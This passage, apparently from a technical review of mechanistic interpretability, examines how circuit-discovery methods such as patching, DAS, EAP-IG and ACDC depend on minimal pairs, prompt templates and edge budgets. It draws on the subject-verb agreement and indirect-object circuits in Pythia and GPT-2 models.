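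Human raters gave the features in the agreement circuit an average of 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, against 30.2 for neurons. However, a circuit made of features still depends on the chosen data. In a 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues object that some earlier methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer" because they need curated data. Their own agreement circuits also start from curated pairs, although their circuits for automatically discovered behaviours do not. Researchers no longer have to guess which concepts the model uses, but they still choose to vary grammatical number within each pair.

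### A circuit of 18 neurons and one head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B. The study used 400 pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", with only single-token nouns and verbs. Ten neurons at the subject send their output to attention head 13.7, which carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the last token. Eight more neurons there influence the verb.

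They tested the circuit in two ways, measuring the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms. On new sentences with a prepositional phrase, this difference averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their means lowered it to 0.76, and they call this 78% drop necessity. Inserting the circuit's activations from the other prompt lowered it to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the other prompt's −3.48, and they call this percentage sufficiency.

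| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in the search | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening words | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The result for sentences without intervening words suggests that Pythia-1B doesn't have an entirely separate mechanism for them. But Yao and colleagues found only a weak effect when they inserted activations from these sentences into sentences with other structures. The circuit also failed on templates with an added adverb.

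The circuit also depends partly on manual choices. Yao and colleagues added a few neurons that another method had found, then removed those that made little difference. They excluded the first MLP layer at the subject because ablating it disrupted the whole model. They suspect that this layer identifies the subject's grammatical number, in which case their circuit would show how the model transports that information but not how it recognises it.

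The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but only about as much to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns. If a researcher replaced their activations with their values on a word that isn't a noun, a plural subject would look singular, while a singular subject would hardly change. This ablation could therefore seem to harm agreement only in sentences with plural subjects.

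Yao and colleagues also examined the model at different points in training. After 2,000 steps, two heads in the last layer, 15.7 and 15.2, carried almost all the number information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 was the most important. Accuracy changed little, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training. The researchers used the same pairs and tests throughout, so this change in components reflects a change in the model.

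### When the method fits the pairs too well

Careful pairs don't guarantee that a method finds something the model uses. CausalGym compares seven methods on 29 tasks, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method looks for one direction $a$, a unit vector, that encodes the relevant property in the residual stream. If $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ are the activations on the two prompts, the intervention replaces $f(b)$ with

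$$f(b) + \left(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\right)a.$$

This transfers one number, the position along $a$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arora and colleagues measure the effect as a log odds ratio. If the intervention changes the odds of "is" versus "are" from 8:1 to 1:8, a factor of 64, the score is $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$.

One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds its direction by training it to change the model's output. To measure how much DAS could achieve by training alone, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control. The table gives averages over all tasks for Pythia-1B.

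| How the method finds the direction | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe: trains a classifier to tell the prompts apart | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two average activations | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Principal component analysis: takes the direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but subtracting the control removes most of its lead. It also found effects in an untrained model. A strong result on minimal pairs can therefore come from the method's flexibility.

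*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compared DAS with activation patching on sentences with entirely new words and a different template. The DAS directions did not generalise to these sentences, while patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both the original and the new sentences.

### Do related constructions use the same components?

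Kumon and Yanaka mainly asked whether a model uses the same components for different constructions. They studied two grammatical phenomena, filler–gap dependencies and negative polarity items, in Pythia-1B and several other models. In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "who" leaves an empty place later in the sentence. For example, "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object. Negative polarity items are words such as "any" that need a suitable context, such as a sentence beginning with "No".

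Across seven filler–gap constructions, patching identified the same few heads in Pythia-1B, particularly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. A control task about capital cities, with similar distances between the relevant words, gave a different pattern. By contrast, the important components varied across eight constructions with negative polarity items. The procedure was the same for both phenomena, so it doesn't automatically find shared components wherever linguists see a common category.

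Each prompt in a filler–gap pair calls for a different continuation, but with polarity items, "some" is often acceptable in the same places as "any". Kumon and Yanaka therefore compared the polarity item's probability between the two prompts rather than with the probability of an alternative word.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied all 67 BLiMP contrasts in seven models. They selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream) whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, without using patching. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

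Contrasts from different agreement categories, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average. Agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. But the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when a noun or verb was swapped for another of similar length and frequency. Some of the overlap between agreement categories may therefore reflect a general response to changed words. A unit can also respond to an error the model has already read without helping the model choose the right form beforehand.

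### Whether the linguist's variable is the model's

Minimal pairs have an advantage over contrasts that a researcher invents after looking at a model, because linguists defined number and polarity to describe human language, independently of any guess about attention heads. But a model may not divide up grammar in the same way. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that BLiMP's contrasts involving quantifiers (such as "fewer than six") shared very few units, even though linguists group them together. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), classifiers that recovered grammatical structure from a model's activations did not explain how well the model did on BLiMP.

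Even if a model represents number, changing the subject's number reveals only part of the computation. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" have the same structure, so a component that only works out which noun is the subject could have the same activation on both. Patching would miss this component, although the model needs it to make the verb agree with the right noun. The boundary features that Marks and colleagues found must also vary with number, because otherwise their scores would have been zero.

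Kumon and Yanaka's results are consistent with a hidden step of this kind. When they amplified the three filler–gap heads in Pythia-1B, the model also got better at agreement, but only across prepositional phrases and relative clauses. They suggest that the heads capture sentence structure more generally. Yao and colleagues' search with number pairs had found almost no role in the final model for heads other than 13.7 and 15.2. These results would be expected if a search with number pairs misses the heads that track structure, but they don't prove it, because amplifying a head and patching it are different tests.

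Exchanging the nouns would test this more directly. "The keys near the cabinet" and "The cabinet near the keys" contain the same words, but they have different subjects and need different verb forms. Patching between them could still find components that carry number, so a researcher would have to compare the results with those from ordinary number pairs.

### Odd sentences, rare words and extra tokens

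Templates sometimes produce implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for such sentences and for a lack of variety in sentence structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged the implausible sentences when they introduced BLiMP, but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This is a good defence of an acceptability test, but it is weaker for circuits, because a model might process strange sentences with different components from ordinary ones, and a matched pair would not reveal that.

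Unusual sentences can also be preferable because they limit what the model can draw on from training. Finlayson and colleagues generated their prompts so that the model couldn't rely on word combinations it had already seen. Nonsense such as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" also removes most of the help from meaning. Invented nouns would ensure that the model didn't know the noun either, but a tokenizer would probably split many of them into several pieces. A more direct way to check whether the odd sentences affected the result is to test the circuit on natural text too, as Yao and colleagues did with 80 Wikipedia examples.

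Changing a noun's number usually changes its frequency too. This matters less for patching than for comparing sentence probabilities, because a component that tracks only word frequency should not favour "is" over "are", so it would not affect the logit difference between the verbs. Researchers could also include nouns that are more common in the plural, such as "parents". Bayat Makou and colleagues built separate agreement circuits for nouns of different frequencies.

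The plural may also have more tokens than the singular. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only single-token words, while Arora and colleagues match the last token of each region, which allows longer words. But the last token of a plural may be just its ending, while the last token of the singular is the whole noun. The two activations then differ in more than number, even though the sentences form a minimal pair.

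## Indirect-object prompts that break the assumed algorithm

Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", whereas linguists wrote their minimal pairs with no circuit in mind. All of Wang and colleagues' prompts satisfy the algorithm's assumptions, and they tested the circuit on prompts of the same kind. Critics could call this circular, because the researchers assumed a rule, wrote sentences on which it works, and then found a circuit that appears to follow it.

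### What a test on the same prompts can show

Choosing a narrow set of prompts is not circular in itself. Conmy and colleagues point out that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vaguely defined behaviour, and that explaining a language model on all its inputs is currently intractable. The choice is harmless if the conclusion has the same scope as the data. For example, tests on sentences from 15 templates could disprove the claim that 26 heads produce most of the preference for "Mary" over "John" in those sentences.

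Some of the original tests did have this power. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and several other heads. The simpler circuit had half as many heads, but its average logit difference was closer to the full model's, within about 0.1. However, it did worse than the larger circuit when they removed whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model.

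However, no test on these prompts can identify which rule the model uses. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm in two ways. In one, the answer is whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. In the other, which they attribute to the circuit, the model removes repeated names and outputs the one that remains. A third rule, choosing the name with the fewest mentions, would also work. All three give the same answer on every original prompt and differ only when the indirect object also occurs more than once.

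| Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Not the subject of the last clause | Left after removing repeated names | Fewest mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original prompts) | 2 | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| 2 | 2 | Mary | None | Tie |
| 3 | 2 | Mary | None | John |

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small outside the task, on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier occurrence. The third Duplicate Token head, 0.10, did not stand out. This result isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the indirect-object prompts. But it shows only that two of the heads respond to repetition in general, not that the model chooses a name by removing the repeated ones.

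### Repeating the indirect object

Wang and colleagues tested prompts that break the rule by mentioning the indirect object again in an added sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. As a control, they added the same sentences with the subject's name instead.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the indirect object | Share on which the model prefers the subject |
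|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Subject mentioned once more | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Indirect object mentioned once more | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause of the drop. The researchers had predicted from the circuit that a second "Mary" would impair the model's performance. Because that prediction could have failed, the result is better evidence for the role of repetition than another score on the original prompts. But the model still preferred the indirect object on more than three quarters of the prompts. If it only removed repeated names, it would favor neither name, so about a third of the original logit difference comes from something other than that rule. Wang and colleagues saw the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and acknowledged that their analysis did not explain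 this pattern.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat the indirect object once, and TripleIO prompts repeat it twice. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Prompts | Faithfulness | Circuit's logit difference compared with the model's |
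|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.895 | About 10% smaller |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 | About 30% larger |
| TripleIO | 2.586 | More than two and a half times as large |

The ratio rises because the model's logit difference falls with each repetition while the circuit's stays high. As with the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found, a value of 2.586 means that the circuit lacks something that makes the full model less certain. This can look like very good generalisation, because the circuit gives the right answer where its supposed algorithm should fail.

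### How S2 Hacking works

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to an effect they call S2 Hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. It arises from the way researchers isolate the circuit. The steps are easiest to follow on a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to":

1. In the full model, the Duplicate Token heads can respond twice, at the second "Mary" and at the second "John". Each time, they write a signal that the name has occurred before.
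2. At the last token, the S-Inhibition heads can read both signals. They then have reason to turn the Name Movers away from both names, which weakens the preference for "Mary".
3. To test the circuit, the researcher keeps the Duplicate Token and Induction heads active only at S2. At every other position, including the second "Mary", averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no signal of repetition, replace their outputs.
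4. The S-Inhibition heads now receive such a signal only for "John". They turn the Name Movers away from "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary".

The ablation thus supplies the circuit with information about which name to suppress. The researcher has to know which name is the subject of the last clause to locate S2, and a model needs the same information for the first version of the algorithm. This help makes little difference on the original prompts, where only the subject recurs and the Duplicate Token heads have nothing to detect at other positions, but it determines the answer on DoubleIO prompts.

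The circularity is most serious here because it affects a test that seems to go beyond the original data. A researcher who saw only that the circuit still answers "Mary" might conclude that the 26 heads can handle repeated indirect objects. A fairer test would keep the Duplicate Token and Induction heads active at every position, so that the S-Inhibition heads receive the same conflicting signals as in the full model.

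### Searching again on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues also looked for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original, which favours the original account.

| Prompts | Edges | Overlap with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | – |
| DoubleIO | 120 | 92% |
| TripleIO | 130 | 85% |

The overlaps equal 110/120 and 110/130, so the new circuits contain all the original edges plus 10 and 20 more, respectively. The original heads remain important when both names recur, which they should not if GPT-2 small used an entirely different mechanism. The model seems to use them with some further inputs, which might help it identify the repetition that matters.

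However, Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding to the original one. A search that starts with the original 26 heads is likely to keep them, so the complete overlap in heads is weaker evidence than if the search had started with none. The shared edges also don't show that the model follows the same rule on both kinds of prompt. Depending on their inputs, the same heads could suppress a name because it recurs, because it is the subject, or for both reasons.

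### Mistakes on the original prompts

The rule also doesn't fully describe the model's behavior on the prompts it was meant for. Removing the repeated name from these prompts always leaves the right answer, so a model that followed the rule exactly would never make a mistake.

The blogger ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million prompts that fit the original templates with the subject mentioned first. The model preferred the subject to the indirect object on 1.35% of them, or about 125,000 sentences. The failures were concentrated on certain names. When the subject was Lisa, the logit difference averaged 0.02 if the indirect object was Katie, and 1.82 if it was any other name. In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the failure rate was below 0.1%, with no obvious pattern. The assumed algorithm treats all names alike, so it can't explain why GPT-2 small finds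 Lisa and Katie harder than other pairs.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits reproduce such mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the subject on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. The circuit's average faithfulness on the same data was 0.956, which almost completely hid this difference.

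Errors tend to occur when the model gives competing answers nearly equal scores, so a small change can reverse its answer. But Zhang and colleagues still found a gap between errors and correct answers when they compared cases with equally close scores.

The researchers' belief in a rule also cannot fully explain why the circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors. Three automatic methods searched for edges that preserve the model's whole output distribution, without being told the correct answers, and they reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. A search that averages over thousands of prompts is penalized little for ignoring the 1% on which the model fails.

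### What the object contributes

To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues added head outputs to the original circuit, each at a particular token position. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors on a new test set, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, it reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the selected additions do more than make the circuit generally less accurate.

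Much of the improvement came from the word for the object. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. They replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This corrected 107 of the errors. When they also held the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how strongly the model suppresses the subject, although neither version of the algorithm mentions the object.

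These figures come from errors the larger circuit could already reproduce, so they may overstate the object's role in errors generally. They also fit the original account in one respect, because most of these mistakes pass through the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Inserting only the altered signal of the S-Inhibition heads into the original circuit made it produce the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. The heads respond to more information than the rule allows for.

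### Searching for the worst inputs

A circuit's output can also differ from the model's on prompts that the model gets right. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for such prompts among ordinary examples of three tasks: indirect-object identification, the greater-than task, and the docstring task. In the docstring task, a small model reads a Python function with documentation for some of its parameters and must name the next parameter.

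For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, tested all million pairs with resampling, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. If the full model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean 0.6%.

The first two columns of figures are for free pairing, in which the corrupted prompt could have a different place and object from the clean one. The last three are for matched pairs, which differ only in the ways that pairs in the original datasets do.

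| Circuit | Free pairs: mean | Maximum | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the grounds that the explanation by Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on the place or the object. If the explanation were complete, changing them should do no harm. But the original claim concerned the choice between two names, while the KL divergence covers every possible next word. In eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit's first choice was "them". That is a natural ending for a corrupted prompt such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so the inserted activations may have supplied an answer of their own. In the other two,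 the circuit still ranked the right name first.

The failures on matched pairs are harder to dismiss because the prompts look ordinary. In all ten of the worst examples that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model chose the indirect object and the circuit chose the subject. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital, and Steven gives a kiss to someone the model must name. Such pairs are rare, since 99% of pairs had a divergence below 2.49.

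The dataset has only eight objects, and of these ten prompts, four mention a kiss, three a necklace, two a basketball and one a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Across all the free pairs, kisses and necklaces also gave especially poor results, though some other objects did badly too. The ten worst free pairs are weaker evidence for this idea than they seem, because they contain only six different clean prompts, three of them about basketballs. Zhang and colleagues later traced the object's influence, which makes some effect of this kind plausible, but their finding isn't specific to romance.

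The corrupted prompt also contributes to some of the worst cases. In three of the ten matched examples, the corrupted prompt happens to start with the name of the clean prompt's subject. For instance, the clean prompt begins "Stephen and Jacob" and continues with Jacob as the subject, while the corrupted one begins "Jacob and Kelly". The inserted activations then place Jacob where the indirect object should be. This overlap would be rare with randomly chosen names, so its frequency among the worst pairs suggests that it helps cause the failure.

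A single corrupted prompt had an even greater effect on the docstring circuit, accounting for seven of the ten worst free pairs. The function in that prompt has parameters called "file", "filename" and "files", and all seven times the circuit answered "file", a word that isn't in the clean prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that components outside the circuit play a strong role in the task, perhaps only on certain inputs. With matched pairs, the circuit's wrong answers were usually parameters that appeared in the clean prompt.

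The greater-than circuit did much better. In all ten of the worst free pairs, its top prediction matched the model's. Most of these pairs combined a late start year, such as 1694, with an early corrupted one, such as 1601, so the valid answers differed greatly. The worst of the matched pairs all started in round years. After 1520, for example, the model favoured 30 while the circuit favoured 21, so the circuit may omit the model's preference for round numbers.

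A search like this can't establish the true worst case, but it can put a probable limit on all but the rarest failures. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, with $p$ written as a fraction, and let $\hat{x}_p$ be the value a little higher up, at $p + \epsilon$, in a sample of $n$ independent pairs. Then

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

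where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,736 pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 99% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution, so a search among original prompts says nothing about DoubleIO prompts.

### How much of the explanation survives

The evidence for the heads and their roles is stronger than the evidence for the rule "remove the repeated names". There was no sign that GPT-2 small switches to other heads on the new prompts, and even many of its mistakes depend on the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers. Repetition does causally affect the model's choice, since a second "Mary" removes about two thirds of its preference for that name. But the rule describes only part of what the heads do, because the strength of the suppression also depends on the object,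 and the model can still tend towards the right name when both names recur.

The claim that the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour has weaker support. Variengien, a co-author of the original study, later tested it with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. In a strict version that kept only the direct connections between the circuit's heads, the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, and varied greatly between prompts. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the task, but that many more paths matter and have no short description.

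## Circuits found on variants of one task

The search on prompts with repeated indirect objects built on an existing circuit, so it was bound to return mostly the same heads. A search that starts from scratch on a new version of a task often returns quite different edges. The model may solve the two versions differently, or the two searches may have selected different edges that work equally well.

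In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) argue that prompts for a single task can rely on several mechanisms, which a circuit search merges into one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found circuits that looked specialised but worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that GPT-2 small uses different internal signals depending on the order of the names in the prompt.

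### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao first deliberately mixed tasks such as addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the right object after words such as "Box D contains the". The researchers scored edges with EAP-IG, averaged the scores over 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives the faithfulness of the resulting circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

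| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both because each edge's score is averaged over all the prompts. An edge that scores 1 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on the others averages 0.5 over an even mixture, which can still put it in the top 5%. With an uneven mixture, in which only 30% of the prompts came from the indirect-object task, a mixed circuit in GPT-2 small still did 88% as well on that task as the task's own circuit.

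In the table, 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary for that score, at least alongside the entity-binding edges.

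The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai, Geva and Yao tested with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine with the cruder EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. A search on mixed data doesn't always merge two mechanisms, but when it does, a reader can't tell from a high faithfulness score.

### Transfer tests on 136 pairs of variants

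The same thing could happen within a single task if its prompts rely on different mechanisms. To test this, Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the number of people or boxes, the wording, the position of the box in question, or the labels (for example, replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y"). They compared variants that differed in only one of these ways.

For two variants $i$ and $j$, they found a circuit on each and measured how much worse the circuit from $i$ does on the prompts of $j$ than the circuit from $j$ itself:

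$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$, and $f$ is faithfulness. A transfer fails if the shortfall $\Delta_{i \to j}$ exceeds a noise floor estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts of each variant. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. The table gives counts of pairs of variants over three models.

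| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai, Geva and Yao treat the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Circuits for names and circuits for letter labels failed on each other's prompts in all three models. In Llama, circuits for prompts with three people and circuits for prompts with an added sentence about the indirect object also failed on each other's prompts. The other three pairs compare the last of eight boxes with an earlier one.

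Some of these failures are marginal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third, against 1.08 for the third box's own circuit. This counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's value of 1. The gap was much larger in the other direction, where the third box's circuit scored 0.39 and the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. For the fourth and eighth boxes, one of the two shortfalls was 5.9 points, only just above the noise floor of 5.3. The failure between names and letters in Llama is clearer, with shortfalls of 14 and 10 points and a noise floor below 5.

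### Whether the edge budget causes the failures

All 136 results come from circuits with 5% of the model's edges. Fixing the circuit size can make a circuit fail to transfer between two variants even if the model uses the same edges on both. Suppose, for example, that six edges contribute to the logit difference on both variants, but with different strengths.

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
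|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on variant A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Contribution on variant B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 17 |

With a budget of four edges, the search picks edges 1 to 4 on variant A and edges 3 to 6 on variant B. The two circuits share two of the six edges picked in total, an overlap of 0.33. Each circuit recovers 15/17 (0.88) on its own variant but only 8/17 (0.47) on the other. With a budget of six, the circuits would be identical.

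The published scores suggest that the search causes some of the real failures. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for two-person prompts scored 0.56 on letter prompts, while the circuit for letter prompts scored 0.83. But a circuit of the same size, found only on prompts that mention the subject first, scored 0.77 on letter prompts and 0.85 on two-person prompts, where the two-person circuit itself scored only 0.73. In Qwen, the circuit for three-person prompts scored within 0.04 of the names circuit on names and of the letters circuit on letters, which is within the usual noise.

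The search found these bridging circuits using only prompts with ordinary names, so it can't have merged in edges from letter prompts. The circuits show that a circuit found on names can also work on letters, and that the two-way failure depends on which name prompts the search used. They don't prove that the model processes names and letters the same way, because a single circuit can contain more than one mechanism.

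The budget seems large enough, since 5% of the edges could cover two unrelated tasks. The ranking is more likely the problem, because it can fill the budget with edges that add little on one variant and leave out edges that matter on another.

Weak circuits also produce one-way results. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight boxes. It did about as well on the longer lists as on its own, but those transfers count as failures because the longer lists have better circuits of their own. Transfers in the other direction count as successes; the circuit for eight boxes, for example, scored 1.55 on lists of three. The three-box circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way results.

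The noise floor doesn't account for this kind of variation, because Rai, Geva and Yao resampled the test prompts but did not repeat the search. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, so a second search would have chosen many different edges. The earlier bootstrap experiments also suggest this.

However, noise can't easily explain the results for the position of the box. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last boxes overlapped by 0.41. Circuits also transferred less well between boxes that were farther apart, and the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last. Something in the model changes with position, but a gradual trend could come from parts of one mechanism changing in strength or from a switch between mechanisms.

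### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai, Geva and Yao propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, and then finding a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version of it has five steps:

1. Calculate a separate EAP-IG score for every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score.
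3. Use principal component analysis to compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm (k-means).
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

On mixtures of tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from a single task, although the method never receives the task labels. In GPT-2 small, circuits from these groups were faithful on their own task and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other task. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, as expected from the earlier mixing experiment.

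The results within a task were weaker. Rai, Geva and Yao grouped prompts by edge scores for the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in both directions. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% that random sorting would give. But the circuits from these groups split clearly by variant for only four of the seven pairs, and circuits from random groups split for two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

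The researchers also had to set the number of groups by hand. When the method determined the number automatically, it typically produced about ten groups from two or three variants, splitting single variants across several groups.

Circuits can transfer between groups of prompts with different edge scores. In Llama, the method perfectly separated prompts like "10 + 50 =" from prompts like "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". Yet when the circuit from either kind was tested on the other, it scored within 0.03 of that kind's own circuit. The scores also depend on pairing each clean prompt with a corrupted one, so grouping can't reveal differences in processing that the corruption doesn't affect. Rai, Geva and Yao treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

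### Rare and common words in a copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in the prompt are, which should not affect the required computation. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other words of similar frequency.

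They took words from four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control condition that samples words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. They drew three separate datasets for each of the five conditions. They then ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table compares the circuits' edges and accuracy, the share of prompts on which a circuit's top prediction is the target.

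| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on different bands have an overlap of 0.366, but circuits found on different samples of words from the same band overlap almost as little. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence of specialisation on its own. The band has a statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selects, but circuits lose only one to three percentage points of accuracy on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation.

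In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by the circuits from all five conditions recover only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is therefore too strict. If two edges can do the same job, different searches may find different ones, and then neither edge is in the set shared by all the circuits.

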